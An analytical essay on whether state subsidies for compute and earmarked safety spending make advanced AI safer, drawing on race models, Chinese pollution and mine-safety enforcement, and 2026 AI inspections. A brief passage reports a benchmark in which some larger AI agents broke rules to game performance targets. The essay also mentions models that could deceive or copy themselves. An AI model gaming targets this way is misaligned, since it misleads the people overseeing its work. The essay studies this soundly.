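The strongest case for subsidising language models is that developers learn from one another, so public money is easiest to justify for discoveries they share. When Moonshot published a technique that reportedly made training about 25 per cent more efficient for less than 2 per cent more compute, every rival could use it. But China's state funds mostly buy equity, and shareholders gain when a firm keeps its discoveries to itself. Developers are already under pressure to earn more, and some now require large commercial users to negotiate a licence.

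## What do compute subsidies do to safety when firms are honest?

Some developers will use subsidised compute exactly as the government intended, but the subsidy can still change how dangerous their AI systems are. A developer that pays less for compute buys more of it and decides again how to divide it between capability and safety. (Diverting compute granted for safety is cheating, which is a separate problem.) Cheaper compute allows more safety research, but it also lets every developer race faster to build more capable systems.

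*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models several developers competing to build a powerful and possibly dangerous AI system. Each buys compute and splits it between performance, which determines who wins, and safety, which determines the chance of disaster.

### The race

Two production functions turn compute into performance (p) and safety (s):

p = B · X_p^β

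s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

X_p is the compute a developer spends on performance and X_s the compute it spends on safety. B and A measure how productively it uses each. A 1 per cent increase in performance compute raises performance by about β per cent, and a 1 per cent increase in safety compute raises safety by about α per cent.

The last symbol, θ, is the strength of the safety-performance tradeoff, or the degree to which a more capable system needs more safety compute to be equally safe. If performance rises by 1 per cent and safety compute stays the same, safety falls by about θ per cent. At θ = 0 there is no tradeoff. A negative θ means that better systems are also easier to make safe, as might happen with self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were unsafe.

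Developer i wins with probability q_i, its share of everyone's performance:

q_i = p_i / (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n)

A developer's safety, s, is the odds against it causing a disaster. At s = 9 the odds are 9 to 1, so the developer avoids disaster with probability 9/(1 + 9), or 90 per cent. In the main version of the model, every developer can independently cause a disaster, so the chance that none does, σ, is the product of these probabilities. For two developers at 90 per cent, σ is 81 per cent. In a second version, only the winner can cause a disaster.

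Each developer tries to maximise its payoff:

u_i = σ · q_i − (1 − σ) · d_i − r · (X_s + X_p)

A developer collects a prize worth 1 only if it wins and no disaster happens. If there is a disaster, developer i loses d_i, whoever caused it. A subsidy lowers r, the price of compute. Suppose two developers are equally likely to win, there is an 81 per cent chance (σ) of no disaster, a disaster would cost each of them half the prize, and each spends 0.12 on compute. Each then expects 0.405 from the prize, minus 0.095 for the risk of disaster and 0.12 for compute, which leaves 0.19.

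### When cheaper compute helps

Substituting the first production function into the second gives safety in terms of compute alone:

s = (A / B^θ) · X_s^α · X_p^(−θβ)

Multiplying both kinds of compute by c multiplies the safety term by c^α and the performance term by c^(−θβ), so safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). If α is greater than θβ, more compute makes systems safer. If α is smaller, more compute makes them more dangerous, even though developers use c times as much compute for safety.

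With α and β both at 0.5, safety and performance each grow with the square root of compute, and the threshold is θ = 1. Doubling all inputs raises the safety odds by 19 per cent at θ = 0.5, leaves them unchanged at θ = 1 and lowers them by 16 per cent at θ = 1.5.

This calculation keeps the mix of spending fixed, but real developers would adjust it. Jensen and colleagues therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer wants to change given the others' choices. They repeatedly compute each developer's best reply to the others until the choices stop changing.

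The table compares the two approaches for two identical developers that each start at 90 per cent, with a disaster costing half the prize. The last column gives the model's solution after the price of compute halves, which leads the developers to buy about twice as much.

| θ | One developer's chance of avoiding disaster, inputs doubled | Chance that both avoid it, same mix | Chance that both avoid it, mix adjusted |
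|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91.5% | 83.6% | 82.8% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| 1.5 | 88.3% | 78.0% | 79.9% |

The adjustment makes the effects smaller but does not reverse them. At θ = 0.5, safety improves, so further safety work is worth less to the developers and they put more of the new compute into performance. At θ = 1.5, the growing danger makes safety work more valuable, so safety compute rises by 109 per cent and performance compute by 79 per cent. An auditor would find that the developers had spent their larger safety budgets honestly, even though the chance of a safe outcome had fallen.

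These changes look small because the inputs only doubled. With 16 times as much compute and the same mix, each developer's odds of avoiding disaster would double at θ = 0.5, giving a 90 per cent chance that both avoid it. At θ = 1.5 the odds would halve, and that chance would be 67 per cent.

The result applies to a subsidy that lowers the price of compute for everyone. Chinese cities' compute vouchers come fairly close to this, but Qian and colleagues measured only the vouchers' benefit to customers, not their effect on safety.

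### Backing one developer

A government can also subsidise a single developer. Jensen and colleagues find that, if developers lose something in a disaster, a large enough subsidy of this kind can make a safe outcome as likely as the government wants. The favoured developer gets so far ahead that its rivals can hardly compete, and it can then use its cheap compute for safety.

A smaller subsidy may reduce safety. In the example with θ = 1.5, halving the price for one developer slightly lowers the chance of a safe outcome, from 81 to 80.7 per cent. Cutting that developer's price to a hundredth raises the chance to about 85 per cent, and the developer then wins about 82 per cent of the time. In this example, a government that could afford only the smaller subsidy would do better for safety by giving none.

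The large subsidy works partly because the prize is fixed. If a developer also gains from stronger performance, such as by selling a better model, it has a reason to keep improving its model after its rivals have dropped back. Jensen and colleagues accept that their finding would then no longer strictly hold. This is a serious limit on the finding because commercial developers do sell their models.

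When developers are unequal, the best subsidy policy depends on θ, the strength of the tradeoff between safety and performance. Jensen and colleagues tested a subsidy that halves the price of compute, with one developer twice as productive as the other at turning compute into performance. When the tradeoff is moderately strong, subsidising the more productive developer is best, because a more secure lead reduces the pressure on it to cut corners. When the tradeoff is very strong, subsidising neither developer is better. When it is weak and both developers can cause a disaster, subsidising the leader is worse than subsidising the laggard, because the laggard would respond to a wider gap by neglecting safety.

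Subsidising the more careful developer can also backfire. Jensen and colleagues define a careful developer as one that believes A is low, meaning that safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy, subsidising the careful developer is better. If their beliefs differ only somewhat, subsidising the less careful one may be better.

They also try a second definition, in which the careful developer thinks a disaster would be worse. In many cases, subsidising its less careful rival then does more good. Subsidising the careful developer pushes the rival to cut corners to keep up, and the careful one may not be able to make up for that. Subsidising the rival relieves that pressure, while the careful developer gives up less safety to compete than its rival would. The argument assumes that both mainly want to win, and a developer that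 cared only about safety would behave differently.

These findings assume that each developer knows everything about the others, including what they believe, and that the government can set a separate price for each. Officials who failed to distinguish HSMC from a working chip company are unlikely to know which AI developer is slightly more careful. Jensen and colleagues also checked their claims by solving the model for many combinations of parameter values, which is weaker than a proof.

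### When the subsidy brings in more developers

The model holds the number of developers fixed, so subsidies neither attract new firms nor drive out unsubsidized rivals. This may be the most important omission when applying the model to China's subsidy campaigns, which drew in large numbers of new firms.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a race between varying numbers of firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. When a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed rather than safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe changes sign at a critical number of firms. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy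 (2026), where two of the three authors work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then invest in both safety and speed. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors first and supporting them afterwards.

A subsidy campaign usually increases the number of competitors at first, because it funds duplicate efforts, and the number falls only when the money runs out. But most of the 130 or so Chinese models of 2023 were never close to winning a race to AGI. An extra developer probably adds to the competitive pressure only if the leaders think it could overtake them, so subsidies to weak firms may waste money without making the race more dangerous.

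In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan calculates how the chance of catastrophe depends on the number of companies racing. The calculation starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three companies race at full speed and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. With two companies it would be 53 per cent, and with four 81 per cent. These figures show what the scenario implies and are not forecasts.

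In Li Gan's model, a rule that forces every company to raise safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its compute lowers the chance of catastrophe to 53.6 per cent. The companies respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of their compute, which cancels part of the gain. The model probably overstates this reaction, because its companies earn nothing from serving customers during the race and so can take all the extra compute from them. No real company could keep that up for long.

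The timing of the support may also matter. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan considers a regulator that keeps a single developer's capability research on schedule while moving compute from customers to safety. In this setting, spending more of that compute early works best, because what researchers learn early lowers the risk at every later stage. A government paying for safety compute would have the same reason to pay early, before the most capable systems exist.

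### How strong is the tradeoff in practice?

In Jensen and colleagues' model, a general compute subsidy makes AI safer if θ is below α/β and less safe if θ is above it. If safety research responds to compute half as strongly as performance does, this threshold falls from 1 to 0.5, and a fairly mild tradeoff is enough to make the subsidy harmful. Safety research could easily respond that weakly if it is short of ideas and skilled people more than of processors. Jensen and colleagues note that far less research exists on how safety responds to compute than on how performance does.

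No study has measured θ directly. That would require making models more capable while holding safety work constant, then measuring the odds of disaster. Researchers have instead compared safety test results across models whose developers did different amounts of safety work. These comparisons come closer to measuring the combined effect, α − θβ, and only for the kinds of harm that the tests cover.

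Some of these results favour cheap compute. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that models trained with more compute tended to score better on two common safety tests of how well a model's answers match people's preferences. Across dozens of models, scores on the two tests had correlations of 62 and 79 per cent with general capability, and almost the same with compute. (A correlation of 100 per cent would mean identical rankings.)

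But people prefer answers from more capable models, so these tests largely measure capability. They give little evidence of whether a model would do something dangerous. Ren and colleagues did not find the same link between capability and scores on every safety test, and they found it hard to predict which tests would show it.

Results on resistance to misuse are less encouraging. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found hardly any relation between how capable a model is and how well its safeguards withstand attack. The strength of the safeguards depended mostly on the effort and resources the developer put into them. This suggests that extra compute strengthens a model's safeguards only if the developer chooses to use it that way, and that a determined developer can overcome the tradeoff.

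Larger models do not behave consistently better or worse under pressure to meet performance targets. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested AI agents that could meet their targets by breaking rules. In one family of models, the larger version behaved worse than the smaller one and found ways to game the target. In another, the larger version was more likely to foresee the harm, refuse the shortcut and report that it had missed the target. Models in the same family probably had similar training, so size explains more of the difference between them than it would between models from different companies.

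The kind of failure may change too. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separates errors a model makes consistently from errors that vary between attempts. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more their failures varied, making them more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. The effect of model size again differed between experiments.

So θ probably has no single value. For ordinary helpfulness it looks low or even negative. For resistance to misuse, the developer's effort seems to matter more than the model's capability. No one has measured θ for loss of control over very capable systems, which is the risk the race models address, and a government cannot infer from everyday tests that cheaper compute would reduce that risk.

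### Subsidies, audits and fines

A government could subsidise or require safety work itself, instead of making all compute cheaper. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. A travel agency, for instance, might use the model in a chatbot that sometimes gives customers bad legal advice. Such accidents lose the agency money and damage its reputation. Both the supplier and the firms can pay for more safety training, which makes accidents rarer, though each extra unit helps less than the last.

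Competition makes the firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, the opposite of its effect in the race models. The effects differ because an agency whose chatbot misleads customers itself pays for the accident, while much of the harm from a catastrophe falls on others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are spread out, delayed or hard to trace.

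The supplier may still spend too little on safety training. The training helps every firm at once, but the supplier's negotiated fees give it only part of the benefit. The firms would gain collectively by paying for more training, but they negotiate separately, so nobody arranges this.

To compare the policies, suppose a firm's expected loss from accidents, in thousands of yuan, is 2,000 divided by the square root of its safety spending, and the supplier adds no safety training of its own. Without any policy, the firm minimises its total cost by spending 100 on safety, and it expects to lose 200 to accidents. Each policy in the table raises its safety spending to 159, which makes accidents about a fifth rarer.

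| Policy | Total safety spending | Firm's cost, including accidents and fines | Effect on the public budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 300 | None |
| State pays half of safety spending | 159 | 238 | Costs 79 |
| Minimum standard of 159, enforced by audits | 159 | 317 | Costs the price of the audits |
| Fines that double the cost of an accident | 159 | 476 | Brings in 159 |

The subsidy is the only policy that leaves the firm better off. The state pays 79 for 59 of additional safety spending because much of the money covers work the firm would have done anyway. Standards and fines cost the government much less but cut the firm's profit. Tsoy warns that firms facing strict rules may stop using the model, or the supplier may leave the market.

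The effect of a subsidy also depends on who gets it. If the firms are already paying for safety training, the subsidy has to go to them. A small subsidy to the supplier achieves nothing, because the firms cut their own spending by as much as the supplier's training adds. If the supplier already does so much training that the firms spend nothing, the subsidy has to go to the supplier.

Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly, which makes all these policies look better than they would be in practice. A subsidy for safety training would also encourage firms to relabel other spending as safety training, much as research tax breaks have encouraged them to relabel spending as research. A minimum standard needs a test of whether a model is safe enough, and the evidence on θ suggests that such tests are still poor for the most serious risks.

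Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risk and considers only smaller, more frequent errors. Fines work by making firms expect to pay for accidents. A company that caused a catastrophe probably couldn't pay for it, and there might be nobody left to collect the fine. For such risks, regulators would have to fine firms for unsafe development before any harm occurred.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, studied fines and rewards of this kind. In each round of their game, two developers share the income from their products in proportion to their speed. Suppose the income is 4, safety precautions cost 1, and a developer that skips them works three times as fast. If both take precautions, each earns 1 after costs. If only one does, it earns nothing and its rival earns 3. If neither does, each earns 2. Before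 counting the risk of disaster, a developer earns 2 more by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does, so a fine or a reward of more than 2 would make taking them more profitable.

Fines and rewards therefore change the choice equally in this example, but they can have different side effects. Jensen and colleagues summarise the work as finding that both can reduce risk under some conditions, but only taxes on unsafe development can go too far and hold back useful innovation. They add that the study assumes no competition between countries. A government may hesitate to fine its own developers if it thinks foreign rivals will face no fines. Paying its developers to be careful is politically easier, even where a fine would have cost the public nothing.

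## What happened when firms were told to spend on safety or clean-up?

Subsidies, standards and fines for safety work all depend on someone checking that firms did the work. Theoretical models often assume perfect checking, so China's attempts to make firms protect people from harm are a better guide. These attempts differ from the solar and electric car campaigns because the firm gains little from the result. A solar panel maker wants its panels to work because it has to sell them, but a power station that removes sulphur from its smoke sells no more electricity, and the benefit goes to the people downwind.

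### Scrubbers that plants left switched off

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, a toxic gas that also forms some of the fine particles in haze. A scrubber removes most of it from a power station's exhaust, usually with a mixture of water and limestone. *China's rapid deployment of SO2 scrubbers* (Xu, Williams and Socolow, 2009) reports that China installed them quickly after its five-year plan for 2006 to 2010 called for a 10 per cent cut in emissions. In both 2006 and 2007, Chinese plants added as much scrubber capacity as the United States had in total. The share of coal power capacity with scrubbers rose from 10 per cent at the end of 2005 to 48 per cent two years later.

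The scrubbers were almost certainly real, because a plant had to run a new one for 168 hours without a break before the environment agency would register it. But in April 2007 the agency reported, after field inspections, that fewer than 40 per cent were officially ready and running reliably.

Plant managers had a financial reason to leave their scrubbers off. Grid companies paid plants with scrubbers an extra 0.015 yuan per kilowatt-hour, according to a presentation published by NEASPEC (2022), an environmental programme run by North-East Asian governments. That is about $2 per megawatt-hour. Plants received this premium for having a scrubber, so it covered the cost of buying one but gave them no reason to run it. The only other incentive was a charge on emissions. Running a scrubber cost about $1.20 per megawatt-hour in the United States (Xu and colleagues had no Chinese figure). The charge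 for not running one was due to double to about $1.30 by 2010, so it was probably about 65 cents beforehand. Before the increase, a plant producing a million megawatt-hours a year would have paid roughly $1.2 million to run its scrubber, or $650,000 to leave it off.

In July 2007 the government required plants to install monitors that sent readings to the authorities in real time, and tied the premium to the share of time the scrubber ran. A plant that ran its scrubber constantly earned the full $2.0 per megawatt-hour. The premium fell to zero at 80 per cent, and below that the plant paid a penalty, which reached $9.9 if the scrubber never ran. The plant in the example would now gain about $0.8 million a year by running its scrubber constantly and lose $9.9 million by leaving it off. In the coastal province of Jiangsu, scrubbers ran 62 per cent of the time in May 2007 and 97 per cent in July.

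The July figure for Jiangsu came from the new monitors. The plants' own reports would have meant little, because plants there had generally reported normal operation before the change, and later checks found much shorter running times. Xu later interviewed plant managers and concluded that most scrubbers appeared to be operating properly, because managers now had a financial reason to run them and were much more likely to be caught if they did not. The government had also hired more inspectors, who had relatively few places to visit. At the end of 2009, scrubbers covered 461 gigawatts of capacity at only 503 plants. Interviews are weak evidence on their own, since managers have a strong reason to say that their equipment is running.

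Like the mileage rule for electric vehicles, the new terms paid for use, so the payment was only as reliable as the meter.

### Checking the monitors from space

Power stations own the monitors in their chimneys, and their staff can tamper with them. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) checks the monitors against readings from a NASA satellite. Until July 2014, existing coal plants could emit up to 400 milligrams of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre of exhaust. The limit then fell to 200 in most places and to 50 in "key regions", the crowded and polluted areas around cities such as Beijing and Shanghai.

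The researchers collected hourly monitor readings from 256 plants in four provinces. The satellite measures all the sulphur dioxide above an area, so its readings do not separate one plant's emissions from those of its neighbours. The researchers therefore compared the two measures at 35 relatively isolated plants, each with at least half of the generating capacity within 35 kilometres. They estimated how far each measure fell after the deadline, allowing for the weather, the season and differences between plants.

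| Isolated plants | New limit, mg per cubic metre | Fall on the plants' monitors | Fall on the satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 or 200 | 37% | 18% |
| Outside the key regions | 200 | 33% | 21% |
| In the key regions | 50 | 51% | None |

These are logarithmic percentages, which overstate large falls, so the 51 per cent is about 40 per cent in ordinary terms. The satellite should show a smaller fall than the monitors because it also picks up gas from other sources. For plants outside the key regions that had at least 70 per cent of the local capacity, the two measures fell by almost exactly the same amount, about 27 per cent. So where the rule was moderate, plants did clean up, and their monitors were broadly accurate.

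In the key regions, the monitors showed the largest fall but the satellite showed none. Karplus and colleagues suspect that some plants falsified readings or left out bad ones. Plants there reported much better compliance after gaps in their data, which lasted 19 days on average. The penalties for falsifying data had been lower than those for breaking the limit, so a plant that could not meet the limit had a reason to do so. Plants may also have moved production to boilers without monitors, which would have lowered the readings without lowering the pollution. Other factories nearby did not seem to explain the mismatch, because their monitors showed no significant change.

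This is good evidence of misreporting, but it comes from few plants. Judging by the number of observations, only about seven of the 35 were in key regions. The satellite estimate for those regions has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. If satellite readings had tracked the monitors as they did elsewhere, they would have shown a fall of about 33 per cent, well outside that margin. But the monitors' 51 per cent is also imprecise, so the true gap could be much smaller.

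Many plants also reported their own failures. After the deadline, the share of hourly readings in key regions that met the limit dropped from 100 per cent to around half. So manipulation was far from universal, and it seems to have occurred mostly where the limit was hardest to meet.

### Did the air get cleaner?

China's sulphur dioxide emissions fell from a peak of 36.6 million tonnes in 2007, the year the state tied payment to running scrubbers, to 8.4 million in 2016, according to satellite-based estimates in *India Is Overtaking China as the World's Largest Emitter* (Li, McLinden and colleagues, 2017). India's rose by about half over the same period. Forecasters had not expected China's fall, and all but one of the projections reviewed in the paper had the country still emitting more than 15 million tonnes in 2030.

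Slower economic growth cannot explain most of the fall. China burned about 50 per cent more coal in 2015 than in 2005, while emissions per tonne of coal dropped by roughly 80 per cent. The number of people exposed to harmful levels fell from more than 450 million in 2013 to 99 million in 2016. The national totals are approximate because the researchers scaled them up from the large sources the satellite could detect. Haze remained severe because it also has other causes.

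Satellite data also supported China's official figures for nitrogen oxides, another pollutant from burning fuel. The five-year plan for 2011 to 2015 called for a 10 per cent cut. De Foy, Lu and Streets (2016), in *Satellite NO2 retrievals suggest China has exceeded its NOx reduction goals*, studied 18 heavily polluted areas and found that pollution generally rose until about 2011 and then dropped strongly. This agreed well with the government's inventories, which ran to 2014.

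Widespread cheating in 2007 and suspected cheating in 2014 were therefore compatible with a large real improvement. The satellite provided a check because no plant manager, mayor or Chinese ministry could alter its readings or benefit from them. But this method works only for harms that leave a detectable trace outside the firm, which most dangers inside a mine do not. Sulphur dioxide does, and because it stays in the air only briefly, the readings reflect recent emissions.

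### Safety money and the count of the dead

China requires mines and other dangerous businesses to set aside money for safety. For coal mines, the amount is a fixed sum per tonne dug. This is probably the closest older equivalent to a rule that AI developers must spend part of their budget on safety. Like the research tax cut, it gives firms a reason to relabel existing spending. Suppose a mine digs a million tonnes a year and must set aside 15 yuan per tonne, or 15 million yuan. If it already planned to spend 6 million on new lighting, pumps and roof supports, it can charge those to the fund, and the rule adds only 9 million yuan in spending. If it can also charge ordinary machinery, the rule adds even less. An auditor can confirm that the money left the fund and that the invoices are genuine without knowing whether the mine is safer.

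Inspectors could find out by going underground, but they do not visit every firm equally. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) found that Chinese firms with a former high official among their top executives had higher worker death rates and received few safety inspections, if any. After a fatal accident, a connected firm's share price fell and its well-connected executives tended to leave. Fisman and Wang call this suggestive evidence that connections help a firm avoid the cost of prevention but do not protect it after an accident. The finding is relevant to AI because many developers, like the Wuhan chip foundry, now have state shareholders.

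China also set targets for deaths instead of spending, which seems to avoid both problems because a death is the harm itself. These "death ceilings" set the number of accidental deaths a province should not exceed in a year, and officials who went over them risked their promotion. In a separate study, the same two economists found that recorded deaths bunched just below the ceilings.

Accidents are partly a matter of luck, so if the ceiling is 100 deaths, a province that is trying hard should end the year with 101 about as often as with 99. If many provinces report 98 or 99 and hardly any report 101 or 102, someone is controlling the total. A province at 97 in December might save lives by shutting its riskiest mines for a month, or it might only change its records, by listing a death under another heading or dating it to January. Either response could produce the bunching, but officials can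 control records much more precisely than accidents, so a sharp break at the ceiling is more likely to come from manipulation.

Deaths were the right thing to measure, but the officials judged by the death ceiling were also responsible for the numbers, so a fall in recorded deaths is weak evidence that fewer people died. Hospital or insurance records would be a better check, provided that the people who keep them are not judged by the same ceiling.

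### What an AI service must do before it opens

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for several aims. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services have had to follow national rules, which include protecting personal information. Developers that offer their own models to the public must file with the authorities, while firms that build products on someone else's filed model must register separately. *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 1,245 services had completed the filing and 955 applications or functions had registered by 31 October 2026.

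The assessment for the filing mostly covers the content a model generates. Officials' 2024 technical standard for the assessment lists 31 risks, beginning with content that breaches "core socialist values", such as calls to subvert the state. Others include discrimination, breaches of privacy and the theft of trade secrets. Providers may carry out the assessment themselves. They are also told to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological weapons, but the standard includes no test for these abilities.

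Enforcement has a similar emphasis. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) describes a national campaign by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, against false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and content that harms children. By September the authorities had removed 5.61 million items and acted against more than 49,000 accounts. These figures measure the regulator's activity, and would rise if the censors became more thorough or if people produced more harmful material.

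Some *anquan* ("safety" or "security") work protects people from harm, such as scammers using cloned voices to steal from pensioners. Other work serves political control, and a model can refuse every forbidden question about the Communist Party while remaining easy to use for hacking. A company that reports heavy spending on *anquan* may mean either kind of work.

Officials' concerns about AI go beyond the tests a service must pass and include more severe dangers. The Ministry of State Security, which handles intelligence, has warned that AI could help people make weapons and spy on China, and that cheap, persuasive text could threaten the party's hold on power, according to *2026* by the translator Cowhig (2026). In September 2026 the minister, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system*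 (2026). Earlier that month an official of the internet regulator set out five kinds of AI risk, and 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) lists loss of control and the difficulty of explaining models among the topics.

### What the police found in 2026

Police have their own power to inspect AI firms. A decree that took effect on 1 October 2026 extended their inspections from internet services to companies that process data, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Expands Public Security Inspection Powers Across Corporate Networks* (2026). On 6 December the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security published the results of a year of checks on AI models and services that had already filed or registered. The fullest account is IT之家's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026).

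More than 60 per cent of the inspected firms had problems with where their training data came from, how workers labelled it or how the firm used it. One leading developer had left the vetting and training of its outsourced labellers entirely to its suppliers and knew nothing about either. More than 200 services had not followed the graded protection scheme, which requires operators to classify their systems by importance, have them tested and file the results with the police. Inspectors also found that some services leaked passwords or personal information, and some let people use a model without proving who they were.

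The bureau said the most widespread form of false compliance was firms buying security equipment they did not use and announcing rules they did not follow. The same thing happened with the scrubbers before July 2007. The bureau also said that most operators still focused their protection on getting models to produce fewer wrong statements, and had no verifiable control over their outputs or data. This is roughly what one would expect when the entry test focuses on the statements models produce.

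The bureau did not say how many firms it inspected or how it chose them, so the 60 per cent may not describe the whole industry. If police picked firms they already suspected, the true share is lower. The 200 services are about 9 per cent of the 2,200 that had filed or registered by the end of October, but police may not have checked them all, so the real share could be higher. A missing certificate does not prove that a system is insecure, just as Chery's missing sales certificates did not prove fraud. Leaked passwords are stronger evidence because they are a failure of the system itself.

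The police statement gives no sign that harm has fallen. It says that people are increasingly using AI to commit crimes, and that fraud using fake voices, faces and documents is a growing risk. But AI use has also grown enormously, so harm might have risen faster without the rules, and nobody has a comparison that would settle the question. The bureau stressed that filing is an entry procedure and does not prove that a service is secure.

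Police inspectors are more independent than a firm's own assessors, and they published bad results about services that another government body had approved. But they mostly examined ordinary security and data handling, and they announced no penalties. Outsiders can check very little. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety test results for 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. Only nine models had results at or before launch. Companies may have tested more models privately, and many of the 857 were probably minor versions of others.

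The bureau now wants firms to keep records that show where their data came from and how they used it. It warned that if a firm cannot prove it followed a rule, inspectors may treat that as evidence of poor management. This would make unused equipment riskier to own, much as the 2007 penalties did for idle scrubbers. But firms would write the records themselves, so inspectors would still need a way to tell accurate logs from invented ones.

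## Would money earmarked for AI safety become a label?

Several AI researchers and campaigners want AI developers to spend a set share of their money or compute on safety, much as Chinese coal mines must set money aside for mine safety. Whether such a rule would make AI safer depends on what developers count as safety spending.

### Proposals for a fixed share

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers made the best-known earmarking proposal in *Science* in 2024, calling on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

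Newer proposals mostly measure compute. In the LessWrong forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) wants companies to devote 25 per cent of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on Epoch AI's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. ptd takes the 25 per cent from nuclear power, where, by ptd's reading, safety often accounts for 20 to 30 per cent of a plant's capital cost. ptd admits that the share is too low for the danger but hopes companies might accept it now and set a precedent.

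The think tank IFP proposes that experts first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. The government would then push companies that crossed a set threshold, and only those companies, to move resources into safety work or into serving more users.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting capability research instead of setting a minimum for safety. In their illustration, a company cuts capability research from 66 to 20 per cent of its compute and uses most of the freed compute to serve customers.

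No government appears to have adopted a fixed share for safety, either as a rule for developers or in its own AI budget. In the United States, the nearest official step is a White House accord of 29 September 2026. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it, and its commitments to safety practices are voluntary.

### Paying for what can be counted

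In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, rewarding those tasks draws effort away from the others if they all need the same time and attention. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, has less time to encourage curiosity, which the tests don't measure.

An AI lab with a safety quota is in a similar position. A government can count some of its safety work, such as staff hours booked to safety or the number of tests run. It can't easily count whether researchers followed up a strange result, or whether a manager listened to someone who wanted to delay a release. Call the countable effort m and the uncountable effort u, and suppose the lab chooses both to maximise

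(6 + α)·m + 6·u − ½·m² − ½·u² − ½·m·u

The two 6s represent the lab's own reasons to do safety work, such as protecting its reputation. α is the government's reward for each unit of countable work. The squared terms make each extra unit cost more than the last. The final term reflects that the two kinds of work compete for the same people's time.

Without a reward, the lab puts 4 units each into m and u. With a reward of 3, m rises to 8 and u falls to 2. An auditor would see safety work double but would miss the drop in u. A quota requiring 8 units of countable work would have the same effect, because the lab's best choice of u would still be 2.

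The public gains only if the 4 extra units of m are worth more than the 2 lost units of u. If b_m and b_u are the public value of one unit of each, the best reward is

α = (b_m − ½·b_u) / (1 + ¾·r·σ²)

where r is the lab's dislike of risk and σ² is the amount of luck in the measurement. A noisier measurement calls for a weaker reward. If uncountable work is worth more than twice as much as countable work, the top line is negative and the government should offer no reward at all.

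The conclusion reverses if the two kinds of work help each other. A lab that builds better testing equipment to meet a quota may also make it easier for its researchers to investigate strange results, so that both m and u rise. Nobody has measured which case is more common in AI labs. The calculation also assumes that all the countable work is real, but the lab could instead relabel other work as safety work, which costs much less than doing either kind.

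### Why safety is easy to relabel

Fixing a safety share in advance could be sensible even though nobody knows which safety methods will work. In Li Gan's simulations, committing to a constant share before the technology is known does little harm unless safety work also advances capability, as much of the safety work at labs does.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39 per cent, covered better ways to train models on human feedback. Researchers first developed this kind of training as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot more helpful, so a company would pay for it without any quota. Another 24 per cent were about working out what happens inside a model. Only one paper was about building deliberately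 misbehaving models to test safety methods on, and none covered the risks of AI systems interacting with each other.

Published papers are an imperfect guide, since companies keep some research private. But Delaney and colleagues also conclude that no clear boundary separates safety research from capability research. So while a Chinese manufacturer that reported travel costs as research was making a false statement, an AI lab could report its human-feedback training as safety work and find many experts who agreed.

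A lab can also change its safety share by choosing what to count as safety and what total to divide it by. In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, capability research uses 64 per cent of a company's compute, research with little effect on capability uses 4 per cent, and programs that monitor for misuse by customers use another 4 per cent. The rest serves customers or sits idle.

| What the company counts as safety | Share of all compute | Share of research compute |
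|---|---|---|
| Research with little effect on capability | 4% | 6% |
| The same, plus monitoring of customers | 8% | 11% |

The 11 per cent counts the monitoring as research compute too. The highest figure is nearly three times the lowest, though the company has done the same work in every case.

Outsiders have little evidence for checking a lab's claim that a project is safety research. When Chinese firms relabeled other administrative expenses as research, those expenses fell in their tax records. A lab that relabels a capability project as safety still reports it as research, so its accounts show no such drop.

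### Safety tests that reward capability

If a government judged labs by their models' scores on safety tests instead of by their spending, labs could raise their scores on many of these tests by building more capable models.

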